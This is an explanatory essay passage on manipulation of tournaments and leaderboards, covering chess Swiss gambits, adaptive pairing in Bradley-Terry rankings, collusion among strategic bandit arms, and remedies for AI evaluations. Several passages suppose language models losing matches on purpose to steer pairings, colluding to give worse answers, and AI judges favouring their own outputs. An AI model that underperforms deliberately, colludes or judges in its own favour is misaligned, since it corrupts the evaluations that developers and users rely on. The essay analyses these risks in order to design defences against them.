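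Chess players call a deliberate early loss or draw a "Swiss gambit". *Multi-Tier Tournaments* (2024) describes a tournament in which one of the top five players faced weaker opposition than the other four, partly because he had lost in the first round. Some commentators said that the former world champion Vishy Anand had "played the gambit" in 2019, when he recovered from a surprise first-round loss. But a recovery like this doesn't show whether the player meant to lose.

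In *The Swiss Gambit*, Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner (2023) simulated 1,000 32-player, five-round chess tournaments under the official pairing rules to find out how often a gambit benefits the player who tries it. They assumed that only one player cheats and that this player decides after seeing all the round's other results.

When the higher-rated player reliably won, each tournament had about 12 opportunities for a player to finish higher by losing or drawing on purpose, each worth a little over two places. Tournaments of 11 rounds had about 54 such opportunities, each worth about three places.

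The researchers then drew the results at random, with probabilities based on almost four million real games, and the opportunities nearly vanished. A simulated player looked for them by completing the tournament 200 times for each possible result of the current match, and cheated only if losing or drawing led to significantly better ranks. Even this careful player gained nothing on average, and players who used simpler methods lost places. A gambit gives up points immediately for an advantage that depends on several uncertain matches.

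AI tournaments may be closer to the predictable version. Language models often meet on hundreds of prompts, rather than once as chess players do, which averages out much of the luck. In one of Ajayi and Mitra's round robins, 32 of the 36 pairs had a statistically clear winner. Developers can also run private tests first. But a gambit needs an entrant that can lose in one round and recover in the next, and it works best where the final ranking gives little weight to opponents' strength.

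The timing also differs from that of collusion in a three-team group. Cseh and colleagues point out that a gambit never helps in the last round and almost never in the one before, because any benefit comes in later matches, so organisers who watch only the end of a tournament would miss it.

*Multi-Tier Tournaments* proposes to remove the incentive by letting players with higher Elo ratings enter at a later stage, so that losing rating points would be a disadvantage. This would work only if players care about their ratings beyond the current event. Chess players naturally do, but future ratings matter less for a language model that its developer will replace in a few months.

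### When the choice of pairs changes the ranking

A Bradley-Terry fit does not depend on the order of the results. Under adaptive pairing, though, early results influence which pairs are compared later, and that can change the ranking even if no entrant cheats.

A problem arises when one strength score per model can't describe people's preferences. Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60 per cent of the time. No single set of scores can represent this cycle, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and pairs with more votes influence them more.

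| Sampling | Ranking with unlimited votes |
|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | Three-way tie |
| A and B ten times as often as the other pairs | A, C, B |
| B and C ten times as often | B, A, C |
| C and A ten times as often | C, B, A |

Neighbouring models in each of the last three rows are about 30 points apart on the usual Elo scale, according to a hand calculation. More votes only make these gaps more certain. Sargent and colleagues make the general point that different rules for choosing pairs can produce different rankings from the same preferences, however much data there is.

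The correction is to divide each vote's weight by the probability, at the time, that the system would choose that pair. If A and B were ten times as likely to meet as any other pair, each vote on their matches counts a tenth as much, and the three-way tie returns. Preferences may still form a cycle, but the ranking no longer depends on how often the system sampled each pair in it.

Sargent and colleagues tested this with ten models' answers to real prompts. A scoring model stood in for human voters, so the researchers knew the true scores. In every run, the system chose a tenth of the pairs at random. The table gives the share of runs in which a 90 per cent margin of error contained the true gap between two models, for whichever pair had the lowest share.

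| How the system chose most pairs | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| From the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly close pairs | 50% | 87% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% |

The 2024 rule did well without the correction because it samples the pairs almost equally. Under the 2025 variant, two models from the top 30 per cent are nine times as likely to meet as two models from outside that group. Arena already corrects its scores for unequal sampling, so the uncorrected figure shows the risk for leaderboards that don't, not the size of Arena's own error.

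Adaptive pairing is still worthwhile when the scoring accounts for it. With 10,000 votes, random pairing identified the best model with the required confidence in 38 per cent of runs. Concentrating on models that might still be the best raised this to 52 per cent. Adding an AI judge's predictions, with human votes to correct the judge's bias, raised it to 74 per cent.

The correction works only if the system keeps choosing every pair occasionally. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance of selection falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual rate, where four times as many votes halve the error. An AI judge doesn't remove this limit as long as human choices are partly unpredictable.

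Adaptive pairing also does nothing about dishonest results, and it makes some of them count for more. If the system chooses 90 per cent of its matches from the top five of ten models and the rest at random, a vote on a neglected pair counts about 41 times as much as a vote on a favoured one. Neglected pairs come up proportionally less often, so an attacker who has to wait for them gains little. An attacker who could influence the choice of pairs might gain much more.

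### Options that agree to share the choices

A system that chooses adaptively can also face collusion among its options. The usual mathematical setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, a player chooses one of several "arms" and learns only that arm's reward. The player's regret is the total reward the best single arm would have given over the whole game, minus the total the player received. A low-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to zero in a long game, whatever rewards the arms give.

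*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) treats the arms as people with their own interests. When the algorithm chooses an arm, the arm receives some value, passes on as much as it likes and keeps the rest. The arm is roughly like a contractor who decides how much of a budget to spend on the job.

Suppose one arm receives 1 each time it is chosen and the other receives 0.8. If they compete, the better arm passes slightly more than 0.8 on to the player, so the algorithm chooses it almost every time. That arm keeps about 0.2 per round, and the other gets nothing. If both arms pass on nothing, a typical low-regret algorithm has no basis for preferring either and chooses each about half the time. They then keep averages of 0.5 and 0.4 per round, so both do better than when they compete.

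How the arms sustain their collusion depends on what they can see. If each sees how much the other passes on, it can threaten to pass on everything from the moment the other passes on anything. If they see only which arm the algorithm chooses, they can share the choices equally. An arm that has been chosen less often and is less likely to be chosen next passes on a tiny amount to make the algorithm more likely to choose it, while the other passes on nothing. If the gap between their counts grows too large, the arm that is behind starts passing on everything.

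Braverman and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with low regret against every possible sequence of payments, there are arms that can do this. No arm can gain more than a negligible amount per round by breaking the arrangement, and the player's average income per round tends to zero. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The arms know the algorithm and can work out their chances of being chosen next.
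- They see which arm it chooses in every round.
- They keep whatever they don't pass on.
- There are few arms compared with the number of rounds.
- With K arms, the best arm's average value exceeds the next best's by no more than a fraction 1/K of the best. With only two arms, a version with unequal shares works for any gap.

The result shows that such an arrangement can be stable, but it doesn't show that the arms would find it. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a low-regret algorithm might also produce good outcomes with the same arms.

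The third assumption fits AI rankings poorly. A model that gives a poor answer doesn't keep the quality it held back, and if both models in a pair answer badly, one of them still wins. High ranks are also harder to share than a stream of choices. The theorem would fit better if a service sent paying customers to whichever model had done well so far. Rival companies could then all save money by giving answers that take less computing, and customers would have no better answers to compare them with.

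Leaderboards also have a different aim, which is to identify the best model, and they keep sampling some pairs at random to do so. An algorithm that makes a fixed share of its choices at random keeps choosing bad options, so it doesn't have low regret and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Another obstacle is that a model answering an isolated prompt can't observe how often the system has chosen its rivals.

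Other algorithms resist this kind of collusion. Braverman and colleagues propose asking each arm for its average value and rewarding honesty. The best arm then gets nearly all the remaining rounds as long as it passes on the second-best arm's value each time, and loses them for good if it doesn't. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) gradually eliminates weaker arms and uses bonuses to make honest reporting every arm's best policy. *Robust and Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) cites a more reassuring result, that several standard algorithms withstand arms that fake better results, provided that the weaker arms can fake only a limited amount. This setting is closer to that of a developer trying to push a model up a leaderboard.

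### Playing every match at once

Copies of a model can play all its matches at once, so organisers of AI tournaments can hide the standings until every match is over, a remedy that is not available in football.

When a task doesn't require a response to the opponent, organisers can collect the answers before judging starts and still pair adaptively. Ajayi and Mitra's models wrote a joke for every prompt before the scheduler paired them, and the counselling sessions in *PsychePass* also took place before the judging. The answers can't change in response to the standings, and organisers need fewer comparisons. A model could write a bad joke on purpose, but that joke would be used against every opponent it met on that prompt, so the model couldn't use it to lose only to one particular opponent.

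Games are harder because each chess move depends on the opponent's last one. Starting all the games together gives up adaptive pairing and its savings. A compromise is to play in rounds, use a fresh copy of each model for every match and tell the copies nothing about the table. Developers should not see the table either if they can change their models between rounds.

Hiding the standings doesn't help against colluders that don't need them, such as the Southampton programs or a developer with its own private tests. It is also hardly feasible on a public leaderboard that stays open for months.

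Simultaneous play doesn't make the judges impartial either. Ajayi and Mitra rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges after a small trial in which each awarded itself 87.5 per cent of its own matches. This is weak evidence of bias in GPT-5, because Llama 3.3 70B, which judged the full round robin on similar prompts, awarded GPT-5 84 per cent of its matches. Llama gave Gemini only 63 per cent, so Gemini's verdicts look much more biased. Llama was also one of the nine entrants and finished eighth by its own verdicts, so there is no sign that it favoured itself.

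### How the remedies compare

Organisers could also draw the match order by lot. This stops anyone from planning around a particular last match, but the two teams that play last in a three-team group still know both earlier results. In Guyon's unbalanced group, the risk of collusion would average about 38 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a fixed order in which the strongest team sits out the last match.

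In the table below, "steering" means losing or drawing on purpose to change who plays whom, or when. "Copies" are extra entries from the same developer.

| Remedy | Last-match knowledge | Steering | Copies | Colluding judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Remains, but does less harm if the strongest entrant is idle last | Prevented within the round robin | No effect | No effect |
| Random order | Remains once the last match begins | Prevented within the round robin | No effect | No effect, since a pact can work in any order |
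| Result-dependent order | Remains, with fewer chances to use it | Possible, but changes only when an entrant plays | No effect | No effect |
| Adaptive pairing | Harder to plan for, though the last round remains | Made possible, and more useful when results are predictable | Little protection; similar scores make copies likely to meet each other | Changes which matches they can judge, but not their motives |
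| Simultaneous play with hidden standings | Removed, apart from what private tests can predict | Removed if all pairings or answers are final beforehand | No effect | Hides the standings, which a pact doesn't need |
| Outside judges | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes their own stake in the ranking, but not favouritism or shared errors |
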